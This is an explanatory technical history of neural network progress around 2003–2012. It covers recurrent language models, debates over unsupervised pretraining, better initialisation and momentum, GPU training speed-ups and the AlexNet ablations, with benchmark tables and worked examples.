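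The 2010 paper reported tests of the network on recordings of people reading from the *Wall Street Journal*. A conventional recogniser produced up to 100 candidate transcripts for each sentence, and the language model helped to pick the best. Three recurrent networks averaged with an n-gram model had a word error rate of 15.5%, compared with 17.2% for the n-gram model alone. The networks were trained on only 6.4 million of the 37 million available words, because training the largest already took several weeks. In 2011 the group was able to use all 37 million, and the error rate fell to 14.4%. *Statistical Language Models Based on Neural Networks*, by Mikolov, puts the largest reductions at 20%. That matches the fall from 12.2% to 9.7% on the development sentences, but the fall from 17.2% to 14.4% on the final test is 16%.

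Mikolov and colleagues acknowledged that the rest of this recogniser was far from the state of the art, which may have made it easier to improve. They therefore also tested a strong recogniser for recorded meetings, which had an error rate of 24.1% with an n-gram model trained on more than 1.3 billion words. A single recurrent network trained on 5.4 million words of meetings and telephone calls reached 24.2%, while an n-gram model trained on the same 5.4 million words reached 25.7%. The best combination, three networks with the large n-gram model, reached 22.8%. *Recurrent Neural Network based Language Modeling in Meeting Recognition* (Kombrink, Mikolov and colleagues, 2011) also reports a gain of more than one point on meetings.

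Perplexity did not reliably predict word error rate. The smallest recurrent network in the 2010 paper had a higher perplexity than the n-gram model (229 against 221) but a lower word error rate (13.2% against 13.5%).

### The Penn Treebank record

The Penn Treebank, a collection of *Wall Street Journal* articles, was the closest thing to a common test. Researchers train on 930,000 words, test on 82,000 and use a vocabulary of 10,000, replacing all other words with a single symbol. Mikolov and colleagues noted in 2011 that it was quite rare in language modelling for so many researchers to use exactly the same data and vocabulary. They collected other groups' models and compared them directly. The table shows perplexities from their comparison. The figure for the simple recurrent network comes from the *Extensions* paper, and the last row comes from *Context Dependent Recurrent Neural Network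 Language Model* (Mikolov and Zweig, 2016), a 2012 paper that Microsoft later put online.

| Date of design | Model | Alone | Averaged with the n-gram model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990s | N-gram model with Kneser-Ney smoothing | 141.2 | – |
| 2003 | Bengio's network | 141.8 | 114.8 |
| 2004 | Network with grammatical information | 131.3 | 110.0 |
| 2007 | Log-bilinear model | 144.5 | 115.2 |
| 2010 | Simple recurrent network | 137 | 113 |
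| 2011 | Recurrent network, error passed back several steps | 124.7 | 105.7 |
| 2012 | Recurrent network with topic information | 110.3 | 96.4 |

The row for Bengio's network comes from a later LIMSI program, so it shows what the 2003 design could do with the software and computers of about 2010. The network performed about as well as the n-gram model, but averaging the two lowered perplexity by 19%, by far the largest reduction in the table. Ahmad Emami and Frederick Jelinek's 2004 network held the Penn Treebank record until the recurrent networks beat it.

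Larger combinations of models lowered perplexity further. The Brno group reached 96 by averaging many recurrent networks with the n-gram model, and 79.4 later in 2011 by combining nearly every method available. In one version of that combination, the recurrent networks received almost two thirds of the weight, and the group's own earlier variant of Bengio's design received none. The most useful addition to the recurrent networks was the old n-gram model with a cache, which raises the probability of recently used words. In 2012 Mikolov and Zweig gave their networks a summary of the preceding words' topic, and a combination of models reached 72.9.

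The point at which neural networks overtook other methods on this benchmark is hard to date because the record-holders were mixtures of models. Emami and Jelinek's network, used alone, beat the plain n-gram model in 2004. But a 2010 combination of simple counting methods, with a perplexity of 116.6, was better than the single recurrent network of 2011, and no single network beat it until 2012.

### Was the improvement steady?

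Perplexities on different texts aren't comparable, so the next table shows how much each neural network improved on the best n-gram model trained for the same task. It covers the tests outside the Penn Treebank.

| Year | Text | Training words for the n-gram model | Best n-gram model | Network alone | Averaged | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | Brown | 0.8 million | 312 | 276 | 252 | 19% |
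| 2003 | AP News | 14 million | 117 | – | 109 | 7% |
| 2005 | French broadcast news | 600 million | 70.2 | 80.0 | 66.5 | 5% |
| 2007 | Part of AP News | 10 million | 116.2 | 124.7 | 96.5 | 17% |
| 2010 | Newspaper text | 6.4 million | 221 | 171 | 152 | 31% |

The amount of text clearly affected the results, so it makes sense to compare tests of similar size. With 6 to 14 million words, the reduction grew from 7% in 2003 to 17% in 2007 and 31% in 2010. With about a million words, it grew from 19% on Brown in 2003 to 25% on the Penn Treebank in 2011 and 32% in 2012. Neural language models therefore seem to have improved throughout the decade. The comparison is rough, though, because the texts differ and the 2003 network on AP News had not finished training.

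Progress was probably uneven. On the Penn Treebank, the log-bilinear model of 2007 was no better than Bengio's 2003 design, with a perplexity of 115.2 against 114.8 after averaging. The averaged perplexity fell by 8% between the 2003 design and the recurrent network of 2011, then by another 9% in the following year. Part of that last drop came from topic information, which a cache also partly supplies, and the drop shrinks to 7% when both mixtures include a cache. Progress that year was still much faster than before, and it came when one group in Brno was concentrating on a single design and had made it quick to train. On the Brown corpus, a basic recurrent network trained in about six hours, according to the 2010 paper, while Bengio's group had reported 113 days for its basic program and 26 hours for a faster version.

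No contest provided a single series of scores for this progress. Each group mostly used its own text, and new methods were often compared only with a weak trigram model. In speech recognition, the score measured the whole recogniser, so a gain of half a point could as easily have come from better processing of the audio. The neural network was only one of many components, and it was usually combined with the n-gram model it might have replaced.

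Many practitioners also had a reason to discount results on small texts. Joshua Goodman of Microsoft had observed in 2001 that the gains from many advanced methods vanished as the training text grew, and n-gram models could use as much text as anyone could collect. The Brno group found the opposite for recurrent networks, at least up to 37 million words. In its 2011 experiments on *Wall Street Journal* speech, adding a recurrent network cut the word error rate by 11% when both models had trained on 675,000 words, and by 16% when they had trained on 37 million.

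## Experiments on unsupervised pretraining

Between 2006 and 2010, researchers pretrained many of the networks that set records for neural methods, including the 2009 network that had a 23.0% error rate on TIMIT. By 2012, some of the best networks did not use pretraining. If pretraining caused the gains of those years, a single invention sped up neural network progress. Otherwise, the gains came from changes that could have built up gradually, such as faster computers and better training habits.

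### Why deep networks were hard to train

At each layer, backpropagation multiplies the error signal by the connection weights and by the slope of the squashing function, which is at most 0.25 for the usual logistic function. Unless large weights compensate, the signal shrinks to a quarter or less at every layer, and to under a thousandth after five layers. *Deep learning via Hessian-free optimization* (Martens, 2010) describes how learning in deep networks commonly became extremely slow and then seemed to stop, while the network was still doing badly even on its training examples.

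The layers also depend on one another. Training can't determine which features a lower layer should extract until the upper layers can use them, and the upper layers can't learn much from useless features. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2010) add in *Why Does Unsupervised Pre-training Help Deep Learning?* that the top two layers of a large network can overfit the training set by themselves, so training error may be low even when the lower layers have learned little. They write that researchers often saw deep networks generalise poorly but rarely reported it. Convolutional networks such as LeNet-5 were the main exception to this poor generalisation.

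Another argument for pretraining was that labels carry little information. Naming one of ten digits takes about 3.3 bits, so the 60,000 labels in MNIST supply roughly 200,000 bits. The network trained on MNIST in *A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets* (Hinton, Osindero and Teh, 2006) had about 1.7 million weights. The images contain far more information than the labels, so first training a network to model the images makes it possible to learn many more weights without overfitting.

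### The restricted Boltzmann machine

A restricted Boltzmann machine has a layer of visible units, which hold the data, and a layer of hidden units. Each unit is either on (1) or off (0). Every visible unit i connects to every hidden unit j with a weight wᵢⱼ, and there are no connections within a layer. Mohamed and colleagues give the energy of a combined state of the two layers as

E(v, h) = −Σᵢⱼ wᵢⱼvᵢhⱼ − Σᵢ bᵢvᵢ − Σⱼ aⱼhⱼ

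The constants b and a make individual units more or less likely to be on. The probability of a state is proportional to e^(−E), so states with lower energy are more likely.

Take a machine with two pixels and one hidden unit, with weights of 1 and 0 and all constants at zero. When both pixels are on, the energy is −1 if the hidden unit is on and 0 if it is off. The first state is e¹ = 2.72 times as likely as the second, so the hidden unit comes on with probability 2.72/3.72, or 0.73. The same reasoning gives the two conditional probabilities for a machine of any size:

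p(hⱼ = 1 | v) = σ(aⱼ + Σᵢ wᵢⱼvᵢ)

p(vᵢ = 1 | h) = σ(bᵢ + Σⱼ wᵢⱼhⱼ)

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is the usual squashing function. Units in the same layer are not connected to each other, so they are independent once the other layer is known, and a program can sample the whole layer in one step.

Training should make the training examples probable. The exact rule for doing so is

Δwᵢⱼ = ε(⟨vᵢhⱼ⟩data − ⟨vᵢhⱼ⟩model)

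The first term is how often the two units are on together when the visible layer holds training examples. The second is how often they are on together when the machine runs freely, and computing it exactly takes time that grows exponentially with the size of the machine. Contrastive divergence, which Hinton published in 2002, avoids this calculation by replacing the second term with ⟨vᵢhⱼ⟩₁, measured after the machine has reconstructed the example once.

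One update of the small machine goes as follows. The training example has both pixels on, and the hidden unit comes on with probability 0.73. Suppose it does. The machine now reconstructs the pixels from the hidden unit, turning the first on with probability σ(1) = 0.73 and the second with probability σ(0) = 0.5. Suppose the first comes on and the second stays off. Given this reconstruction, the hidden unit again has a 0.73 chance of being on, and suppose it comes on. With ε = 0.1, the changes in the weights are

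Δw₁ = 0.1 × (1×1 − 1×1) = 0

Δw₂ = 0.1 × (1×1 − 0×1) = 0.1

The machine failed to reproduce the second pixel, so that pixel's connection to the hidden unit gets stronger. The next time the hidden unit is on, the second pixel will come on with probability σ(0.1), or about 0.52 instead of 0.50. (The constants change by a similar rule, left out here.) Over many examples, hidden units come to represent groups of pixels that tend to be on together, such as those in a pen stroke.

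### Stacking and fine-tuning

Each machine learns only one layer of features. To build a deep belief network, the program trains one machine on the data, freezes its weights, and records how its hidden units respond to every training example. It then trains a second machine on those responses, and a third on the responses of the second machine's hidden units.

The justification comes from writing the probability of an example as

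p(v) = Σₕ p(h) p(v | h)

A trained machine defines both p(v | h) and p(h). The next machine keeps p(v | h) and replaces p(h) with a better model of the hidden responses. Hinton and his co-authors proved that, if each machine learns by the exact rule, adding a layer never reduces a lower bound on the log probability of the training data. They acknowledge that this guarantee does not hold when the machines are trained with contrastive divergence. The guarantee also does not extend to classification, since a better model of digit images is not necessarily a better classifier of digits.

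In the usual version, the program then treats the stack as an ordinary neural network. It adds an output layer with one unit per category and trains all the layers together by running backpropagation on labelled examples. Pretraining affects this second phase, called fine-tuning, only by setting the initial weights.

### The digit network of 2006

The deep belief network that reached 1.25% error on MNIST learned the labels and image features together in its top restricted Boltzmann machine. Hinton and colleagues fine-tuned it with an "up-down" procedure instead of backpropagation. Upward passes from real digits adjust the weights that generate images, and downward passes adjust the weights that recognise them. Pretraining alone gave an error of 2.49%, and hundreds of up-down passes reduced it to 1.25%. Training took about a week in all.

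Their comparison with backpropagation was not a controlled test of pretraining, because the networks differed in shape and training. The best plain networks that also ignored the layout of the image had error rates of 1.51% and 1.53%, so the deep belief network made 26 fewer mistakes than the better of them. Another plain network, trained with a less suitable measure of error and no penalty on large weights, had an error rate of 2.95%. Improvements in ordinary training had thus reduced the error by more than five times as much as the new method did.

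In 2007, Bengio, Lamblin and colleagues came closer to a controlled test in *Greedy Layer-Wise Training of Deep Networks*. They limited the top hidden layer to 20 units so that it couldn't memorise the training set and the network had to rely on its lower layers. As Erhan and colleagues recount, the pretrained networks then had lower errors on both training and test examples, which suggested that pretraining made the training itself work better. Bengio's group also found a benefit from training the layers one at a time with labels. Some of the gain from pretraining may therefore have come from building the network gradually rather than from unlabelled data.

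### Four hundred random starts

Earlier comparisons had each used one or a few random starts. Erhan and colleagues chose the best settings for each type of network on held-out digits, then trained each type on MNIST from 400 random starts. They pretrained some networks as stacks of restricted Boltzmann machines and others as denoising autoencoders, in which each layer learns to restore a partly blanked-out input. The two methods gave similar results.

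With pretraining, the error fell steadily as the number of hidden layers rose from one to four, but five layers did worse than four. Without pretraining, the error rose beyond two layers, the results varied more and more between random initializations, and networks with five layers did not train at all.

The team then tested three explanations. The simplest was that pretraining merely makes the weights a better size. To test this, they pretrained a network, recorded the sizes of the weights in each layer, and gave a new network random weights with the same spread of sizes. The table shows average test errors in per cent. Errors typically varied by 0.07 to 0.11 percentage points between starts.

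| Hidden layers | Small random weights | Random weights of pretrained sizes | Pretrained weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.81 | 1.94 | 1.41 |
| 2 | 1.77 | 1.69 | 1.37 |

Matching the sizes of the weights helped a little with two layers and hurt with one. Pretraining removed about 40 mistakes in both cases, so the pattern of the weights mattered more than their size. However, the 2006 comparison included a better network without pretraining, with an error rate of 1.51%. The pretrained two-layer networks averaged 1.37%, or about 14 fewer mistakes, though the 1.51% is a single published score rather than an average.

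The other two explanations predict different training errors. If pretraining helps backpropagation find weights that fit the data better, it should lower the training error. If it is a regulariser, which keeps a network from fitting its training data too closely, it should raise the training error but lower the test error. With two or three hidden layers, pretrained networks did not generally fit the training data better, but they did better on test digits at the same level of training error. Pretraining also hurt networks with very small layers, as a regulariser would, because such networks already have little freedom. Ordinary penalties on large weights helped much less.

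When the team repeated the 20-unit experiment of 2007, pretraining led to a higher training error, the reverse of the original finding. The earlier experiment had stopped training before the networks without pretraining had finished fitting the data. The new result supported the view that pretraining acts as a regulariser.

A test with far more data complicated the idea that pretraining helps by reducing overfitting. The team used a program that generates unlimited elastic distortions of MNIST digits and trained each network on ten million of them. For the pretrained networks, the first 2.5 million were used for pretraining. Because every image was new, there was little risk of overfitting, and the best penalty on large weights was indeed zero. Yet the pretrained networks still performed better, and a one-layer network with pretraining also had a lower error on its ten million training images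 than one without.

To reconcile the results, Erhan and his co-authors supposed that the earliest examples largely determine which region of possible weights a network ends up in. In their account, pretraining puts the network in a region where the features describe the images well, and the network stays there during later training. To support this, they replaced one million of the ten million examples at a time and measured how much the trained network's outputs changed. Replacing early examples changed the outputs more than replacing those in the middle, and pretraining reduced this effect.

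The pretrained networks' lead on ten million images may only mean that the plain networks were training badly. Plain networks with three hidden layers did worse than those with one, even with this much data. They used the standard squashing function and small starting weights, and within three months another paper from the same laboratory had shown that both were poor choices for deep networks. The test also used only one random start per network.

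### Better starting weights

Glorot and Bengio (2010), in *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks*, tracked each layer's activations during training. In networks with the logistic sigmoid, the top hidden layer's activations soon fell almost to zero. They suggest that the randomly initialized lower layers at first provide no useful information, so the output layer learns to ignore them, most quickly by pushing the top hidden units towards zero. The sigmoid is nearly flat there, so little error signal reaches the layers below. A network with four hidden layers recovered after about 100 passes, but one with five never did. The tanh function, which ranges from −1 to 1, is steepest at zero and avoids this problem.

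They also calculated how large the starting weights should be. Suppose a layer has n inputs, and its weights are random with variance Var(W). As long as the units work in the steep middle part of the tanh function, passing through the layer multiplies the variance of the signal by n × Var(W). The customary choice, weights drawn evenly between −1/√n and 1/√n, makes this product 1/3. After five layers of equal width, the variance is down to 1/243 of what it was, and the error signal on its way back shrinks in the same manner. To keep both signals at full strength, the product has to be 1 in each direction. When neighbouring layers have different widths, n and m, no single choice satisfies both conditions, so Glorot and Bengio compromised on

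Var(W) = 2/(n + m)

which means drawing weights between −√6/√(n + m) and √6/√(n + m). For layers of 1,000 units, the range widens from ±0.032 to ±0.055. The whole correction amounts to making the starting weights 1.7 times larger.

They tested it on networks with five hidden layers. In the table, "Shapes" is an unlimited set of computer-drawn images of triangles, parallelograms and ellipses, and "small ImageNet" is a set of tiny greyscale images in ten broad categories.

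| Error (%) | Shapes | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Small ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard squashing function | 82.6 | 2.21 | 57.3 | 70.7 |
| Tanh, customary weights | 27.2 | 1.76 | 55.9 | 70.6 |
| Tanh, corrected weights | 15.6 | 1.64 | 52.9 | 68.6 |

On the shapes, the standard network did little better than guessing among nine answers, and the corrected weights cut the tanh network's error by over 40%. The gains on real images were modest. Glorot and Bengio concluded that keeping signals at full strength eliminates "a good part of the discrepancy" between pretrained and plain deep networks.

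Glorot, Bordes and Bengio (2011), in *Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks*, used rectified units and presented their results as a milestone in closing the gap between networks trained with and without unsupervised pretraining. A rectified unit outputs max(0, x), which is zero for negative inputs and x for positive ones. Its slope is exactly 1 for positive inputs, so it doesn't shrink the error signal during backpropagation. Rectification is closely related to the absolute-value step that had greatly improved convolutional networks' results on Caltech-101.

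### Better training methods

In 2006 Hinton and Ruslan Salakhutdinov used pretraining on deep autoencoders, networks with seven to eleven layers that compress an image into a narrow middle layer and then reconstruct it. Pretraining greatly reduced even the training error, so these autoencoders were the best evidence that deep networks could not be trained without it. Four months after Erhan's paper appeared, Martens beat Hinton and Salakhutdinov's results starting from random weights.

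He blamed the shape of the error surface. Gradient descent takes steps in proportion to the slope, which works badly in a long narrow valley. If the surface curves 100 times as sharply across the valley as along it, the step size has to be small enough that the steps don't bounce ever higher up the walls, and each step then covers at most 2% of the remaining distance along the floor. Progress is so slow that the program appears to have reached the bottom. Newton's method corrects for this by dividing the slope in each direction by the curvature in that direction.

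For a network with a million weights, the full table of curvatures would have a trillion entries. Martens's "Hessian-free" method avoids building this table by computing only the effect of the curvature along one direction at a time, which takes about as much computation as one more backpropagation pass. It then combines many such directions into a single step. Training rarely took more than 200 of these steps, though each required a lot of computation. Overfitting was a serious problem on only one of the three autoencoder tasks.

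Even this machinery turned out to be more than the job needed. In 2011 Olivier Chapelle and Dumitru Erhan, the first author of the 400-start study, used Glorot and Bengio's starting weights and ordinary gradient descent to beat the 2006 autoencoder results. Then Sutskever, Martens and colleagues (2013), in *On the importance of initialization and momentum in deep learning*, added momentum, a method from 1964. The program keeps a running velocity u and moves the weights θ by it:

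uₜ₊₁ = μuₜ − ε∇f(θₜ)

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + uₜ₊₁

If the slope ∇f keeps pointing the same way, the velocity builds up to 1/(1 − μ) times an ordinary step, or 100 times when μ is 0.99. Across the valley the slope keeps changing sign, so the contributions mostly cancel. The table shows squared training errors on the three autoencoder tasks. The momentum column gives the best of several settings, all using a variant by the mathematician Yurii Nesterov that measures the slope slightly ahead of the current position.

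| Task | No momentum | Momentum | Martens's method, 2010 | Martens's method, improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curves | 0.48 | 0.074 | 0.11 | 0.058 |
| Digits | 2.1 | 0.73 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Faces | 36.4 | 7.7 | 12.0 | 7.5 |

The 2010 figures include a penalty on large weights, which raises the training error, so the last column is the fairer comparison. Momentum came close to the figures in that column on all three tasks, but it did not work with badly chosen starting weights. Sutskever and colleagues concluded that earlier attempts to train deep networks from random starts had probably failed because of poor starting weights. They reported only training errors, so their experiments did not test the regularising effect that Erhan's group had found.

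### How much pretraining was worth

*Understanding How Deep Belief Networks Perform Acoustic Modelling* (Mohamed, Hinton and Penn, 2012) gives the clearest comparison in speech. In networks with up to eight hidden layers, trained on TIMIT, leaving out pretraining raised the phone error rate by about one point. Even networks with eight hidden layers trained without much difficulty from random starting weights. The form of the input mattered more. The best networks given the loudness of the sound in 40 frequency bands had an error rate about 1.7 points lower than the best given the compressed measurements that speech engineers had designed for Gaussian mixtures.

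The next table lists comparisons on images between networks of the same type trained with and without pretraining. The third row comes from a University of Toronto tutorial slide, *Unsupervised “pre-training” also helps for models that have more data*, which reports results by Ranzato's group.

| Test | Network | Error without (%) | Error with (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Plain, two hidden layers | 1.77 | 1.37 |
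| MNIST | Convolutional | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| MNIST with distorted copies | Convolutional | 0.49 | 0.39 |
| Caltech-101, 30 photographs per category | Convolutional, rectified | 35.3 | 34.5 |

Pretraining improved every result in the table, though the convolutional networks on MNIST misclassified only ten fewer digits with it, not much more than chance variation would produce. The smallest proportional gain, about 2%, was on Caltech-101, where labels were scarcest, so the table doesn't support the usual view that pretraining helps most when labels are scarce.

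The amount of unlabelled data may matter more than the scarcity of labels. Krizhevsky's 2009 network, pretrained on two million unlabelled images, had an error of 35.2% on CIFAR-10, compared with 52.9% for Glorot and Bengio's best plain network. But Krizhevsky's hidden layer was also ten times as wide, and the single-layer experiments by Coates's group suggest that width alone accounts for a good deal of the difference.

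### The neural curve with pretraining removed

In one view, pretraining was unnecessary because plain backpropagation would have worked all along, given sensible starting weights and more computation. If so, an error curve based only on randomly initialized networks should run slightly above the actual neural network curve from 2006 and rejoin it within a few years. In the other view, pretraining revived interest in deep networks and still helped where labels were scarce. The curve without pretraining would then stay higher on benchmarks with few labels, and the later gains on other benchmarks would have been delayed by years because fewer people would have been working on deep networks.

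Excluding the gains from pretraining hardly changes the trend in MNIST records. Without pretraining, the convolutional network of 2006 would have had an error rate of 0.49% and set no record. The 2003 record of about 0.4% would have stood until 2010, when a plain network reached 0.35% without pretraining. On CIFAR-10, the neural network records of 2009 and 2010 both came from pretrained networks, so excluding them leaves no trend before 2011, when a network trained only on labeled images reached 19.5%.

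TIMIT is the most informative case, because the curve for neural networks there seemed to bend in 2009. If pretraining lowered the error rate by one point, the 2009 deep belief network would have scored about 22.8% without it, instead of 21.8%, with end silences counted. The drop from 24.6% in 2008 would then be 1.8 points instead of 2.8, which is still more than neural networks had gained in the previous 17 years, leaving out the Brno system. This estimate is rough, since the one-point figure comes from later networks with different inputs. Even so, pretraining seems to explain only about a third of the bend, and the rest must have come from something else the Toronto group did, such as training much larger networks on graphics processors.

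The Montreal and Brno neural language models improved through the decade without any layer-by-layer pretraining, and the 2012 ImageNet winner also started training from random weights. The view that pretraining was a detour therefore fits the fall in error rates better, at least on benchmarks with plenty of labels.

It explains the timing less well. Momentum was decades old, and anyone could have made the starting weights 1.7 times larger in 1995. Glorot and Bengio looked for the fault because work on pretrained networks had shown that depth could improve results, and Martens chose his test problems from a paper on pretraining. In speech recognition, Mohamed and colleagues write that the TIMIT results led several leading groups to try deep belief networks on large vocabularies. Retraining an old network with and without pretraining can measure the effect on its score, but not how many people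 would have worked on deep networks if nobody had invented pretraining.

Pretraining on unlabelled data returned in the late 2010s with language models such as GPT and BERT. These models train all their layers together to predict missing or upcoming words in ordinary text, then learn particular tasks from labelled examples. They have more in common with the word vectors that Collobert and Weston shared between tasks in 2008 than with a stack of Boltzmann machines.

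## Experiments on graphics processors, depth and network size

More computation may explain much of the sudden gain on TIMIT in 2009 that pretraining does not. If researchers around 2010 were mostly running known methods faster, neural networks' error rates could have fallen smoothly as computation increased, even where they fell unevenly from year to year.

A graphics processor is a chip designed to draw video game scenes. It has many simple cores that apply the same operation to different numbers at the same time. This suits neural networks because a layer of 1,000 units that receives signals from 1,000 others needs a million multiplications, none of which depends on another's result.

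### Early speed-ups

Oh and Jung (2004), in *GPU implementation of neural networks*, timed a small network that classifies each pixel of an image as text or non-text. The network took 11.7 seconds on an ordinary processor and 0.53 seconds with a graphics card, a 22-fold speed-up. But the network they timed was already trained, and training was harder to speed up.

The first attempt to use a graphics card on MNIST came from Microsoft, where Steinkraus and Simard had helped set the 2003 record. Programmers then had to write every calculation as a drawing task, asking the card for a rectangle whose pixel colours were the numbers they wanted. In *Using GPUs for Machine Learning Algorithms*, Steinkraus, Buck and Simard (2005) trained a plain network with 1,000 hidden units 3.3 times as fast on the card as with their basic processor program. An Intel mathematics library made the processor 2.2 times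 as fast, which reduced the card's advantage to about 1.5 times. With 200 hidden units, the card was slower than the processor with the library. A second card ran seven times as fast but rounded its numbers too coarsely. Backpropagation adds up many tiny changes to each weight, and the rounding lost enough of them to double the error rate.

Convolutional networks gained little more from graphics cards at first. *High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Document Processing* (Chellapilla, Puri and Simard, 2006) reported that they ran 3.1 to 4.1 times faster with a graphics card, and 2.4 to 3.0 times faster when the calculation was reorganised on the central processor. Up to 2006, graphics cards offered only slightly more speed than careful programming did.

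In 2007 NVIDIA released CUDA, a language for writing general-purpose programs for its graphics cards, and the gains grew. Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009), in *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, trained restricted Boltzmann machines of four sizes on patches of natural images. The table shows the training time per million examples.

| Weights (millions) | Dual-core processor | Graphics card | Speed-up |
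|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 8 minutes | 39 seconds | 12.9 |
| 4.2 | 50 minutes | 3 minutes | 16.2 |
| 36.9 | 26 hours | 23 minutes | 68.0 |
| 45.1 | 35 hours | 29 minutes | 72.6 |

The speed-up quadruples between the second and third rows mainly because the processor took 3.6 times as long per weight on the larger machine as on the smaller one. If it had kept its earlier pace, the speed-up would have been about 19 instead of 68. Speed-ups also varied widely between programs. Strigl, Kofler and Podlipnig (2010), in *Performance and Scalability of GPU-Based Convolutional Neural Networks*, reported speed-ups of 2 to 24, depending on the network. According to Cireşan and colleagues, a convolutional program from 2009 achieved a speed-up of about 100.

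Graphics cards let university groups try larger networks. The earlier deep belief networks that Raina and colleagues listed had between 1.6 and 3.8 million weights. They estimated that a network with 100 million weights would take about a day to train on a card, instead of several weeks. They reported only running times, so their experiments don't show whether such a network would have been more accurate.

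### Plain networks on MNIST, 2010

A year later, Cireşan and colleagues at the Swiss institute IDSIA connected speed to accuracy. Most researchers believed that backpropagation failed in plain networks with many layers. The team asked whether it just needed more training time than anyone had given it.

"Deep, Big, Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition" (2010) used no convolution, pretraining or momentum. It drew the starting weights uniformly between −0.05 and 0.05 and gradually reduced the step size from 0.001 to 0.000001. The weight range was probably a lucky choice, because it was close to what Glorot and Bengio's formula, published the same year, recommends. For the hidden layers of the paper's largest network, the formula gives limits of ±0.037 to ±0.063.

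The program distorted all 60,000 training digits again before each pass. It rotated or slanted them by up to 15 degrees (7.5 for 1s and 7s, which are easy to confuse), stretched or shrank them by up to about 20%, and added the elastic distortions of 2003. The networks therefore rarely trained on the same image twice, and the team could use the undistorted training digits to choose which version of a network to keep. The graphics card ran backpropagation 40 times as fast as a CPU.

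| Hidden layers | Units in each | Weights (millions) | Test error (%) | Training hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1000, 500 | 1.34 | 0.49 | 23.4 |
| 3 | 1500, 1000, 500 | 3.26 | 0.46 | 44.2 |
| 4 | 2000, 1500, 1000, 500 | 6.69 | 0.41 | 66.7 |
| 5 | 2500, 2000, 1500, 1000, 500 | 12.11 | 0.35 | 114.5 |
| 9 | 1000 each | 8.86 | 0.44 | 107.7 |

The five-layer network would have taken about six months to train on an ordinary processor. In the first four rows, the error falls steadily as the networks grow, but they gain layers and units together, so the table doesn't separate the two effects. The last row suggests that extra layers alone did not help. That network had more than twice as many layers as the four-layer network, and more weights, but misclassified three more digits. However, each row is a single training run, and the best and worst results differ by only 14 digits.

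The speed of graphics processors would have helped much less without distorted training images. Schmidhuber (2014), in *Deep Learning in Neural Networks*, gives the error as 0.95% when the team only shifted the digits slightly. A network with 12 million weights can easily memorise 60,000 fixed images, so months' worth of training helps only if the program keeps generating new ones.

### Convolutional networks, 2011

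In January 2011 Cireşan and colleagues described a program that trained convolutional networks on a graphics card 10 to 60 times as fast as on a CPU, with the largest gains for the largest networks. One pass through the NORB dataset took 35 minutes on a graphics card and more than 35 hours on a CPU. Graphics cards were also improving quickly, and the program ran two to three times as fast when one card was replaced with a newer model.

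Most convolutional layers were followed by max-pooling, which keeps the largest response in each region. Fully connected layers then classified the image. To save time on MNIST, the team connected each map to a random selection of the maps in the layer below.

| Hidden layers | Maps in each convolutional layer | Units in the fully connected hidden layer | MNIST error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20, 60 | none | 1.02 |
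| 3 | 20, 60 | 150 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 20, 60, 100 | 150 | 0.38 |
| 7 | 20, 40, 60, 80, 100, 120 | 150 | 0.35 |

Adding the third and fourth hidden layers removed 64 mistakes in total, and adding the next three removed only three more. Depth had a clearer effect on learning speed. The seven-layer network had a test error of 2.42% after one pass, 0.97% after three and 0.48% after 17. The four-layer network had errors of 4.71%, 1.58% and 0.68% at the same points and took 34 passes to get below 0.5%. Comparing by passes somewhat favours the deeper network, because each of its passes took longer.

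On CIFAR-10 the team varied only the network's width. Going from 100 to 300 maps per layer cut the error from 20.3% to 19.5% but made each pass take almost five times as long. Going to 400 maps did not lower the error further. Shifting the training pictures by up to 5%, an older technique, had already cut the error from 28.9% to 20.3%, a reduction over ten times as large, while adding about a fifth to the time.

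### The 2012 ImageNet network

AlexNet, the network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012, had five convolutional layers, three fully connected layers and 60 million weights. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* describes several of its parts that Krizhevsky and his co-authors tested on CIFAR-10, where experiments took much less computation.

Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton considered rectified units the most important of their network's unusual features. On CIFAR-10, a four-layer network with these units reached a training error of 25% six times as fast as one with tanh units. They wrote that they could not have experimented with such large networks using the older units. Rectification had also greatly improved results on Caltech-101, where it helped networks generalise from very few photographs rather than fit a large training set quickly.

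The team also used CIFAR-10 to check a form of normalisation. It divides each unit's response a by a quantity that depends on the responses of neighbouring maps at the same position:

b = a / (2 + 0.0001 × Σaⱼ²)^0.75

The sum runs over five maps, including the unit's own. A response of 100 becomes about 44 if the other four maps are at zero, but only 23 if they also respond at 100, so a filter's output is larger when it responds alone. Adding this step cut a four-layer network's error on CIFAR-10 from 13% to 11%. The step resembles the normalisation that Jarrett's group had used on Caltech-101, but does not subtract the average.

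Hinton's group had introduced dropout earlier in 2012 to stop large networks from overfitting. For each training example, the program sets each unit's output to zero with a probability of one half. A unit therefore can't rely on particular other units and has to learn something useful in many combinations. At test time the program uses all the units but halves their outputs to keep the totals about the same as in training. Dropout roughly doubled the number of training steps.

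The network was also trained at a new scale, on 1.2 million photographs at 224 by 224 pixels, compared with CIFAR-10's 50,000 at 32 by 32. The program cut random sections from each photograph and sometimes mirrored them, which made 2,048 versions of each photograph. The network did not fit in the 3 GB of memory on one graphics card, so the team put half the filters on each of two cards, which exchanged results only at certain layers. Training took five to six days, with about 90 passes through the photographs.

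The table shows how much worse the network did without some of its parts. Top-1 error is how often the network's first guess is wrong.

| Change | Rise in top-1 error (points) | Rise in top-5 error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| One card, with half as many filters in most layers | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| No normalisation | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Pooling blocks that do not overlap | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| No random changes of colour in training | over 1 | – |
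| One view of each test picture instead of an average over ten | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| One middle convolutional layer fewer | about 2 | – |

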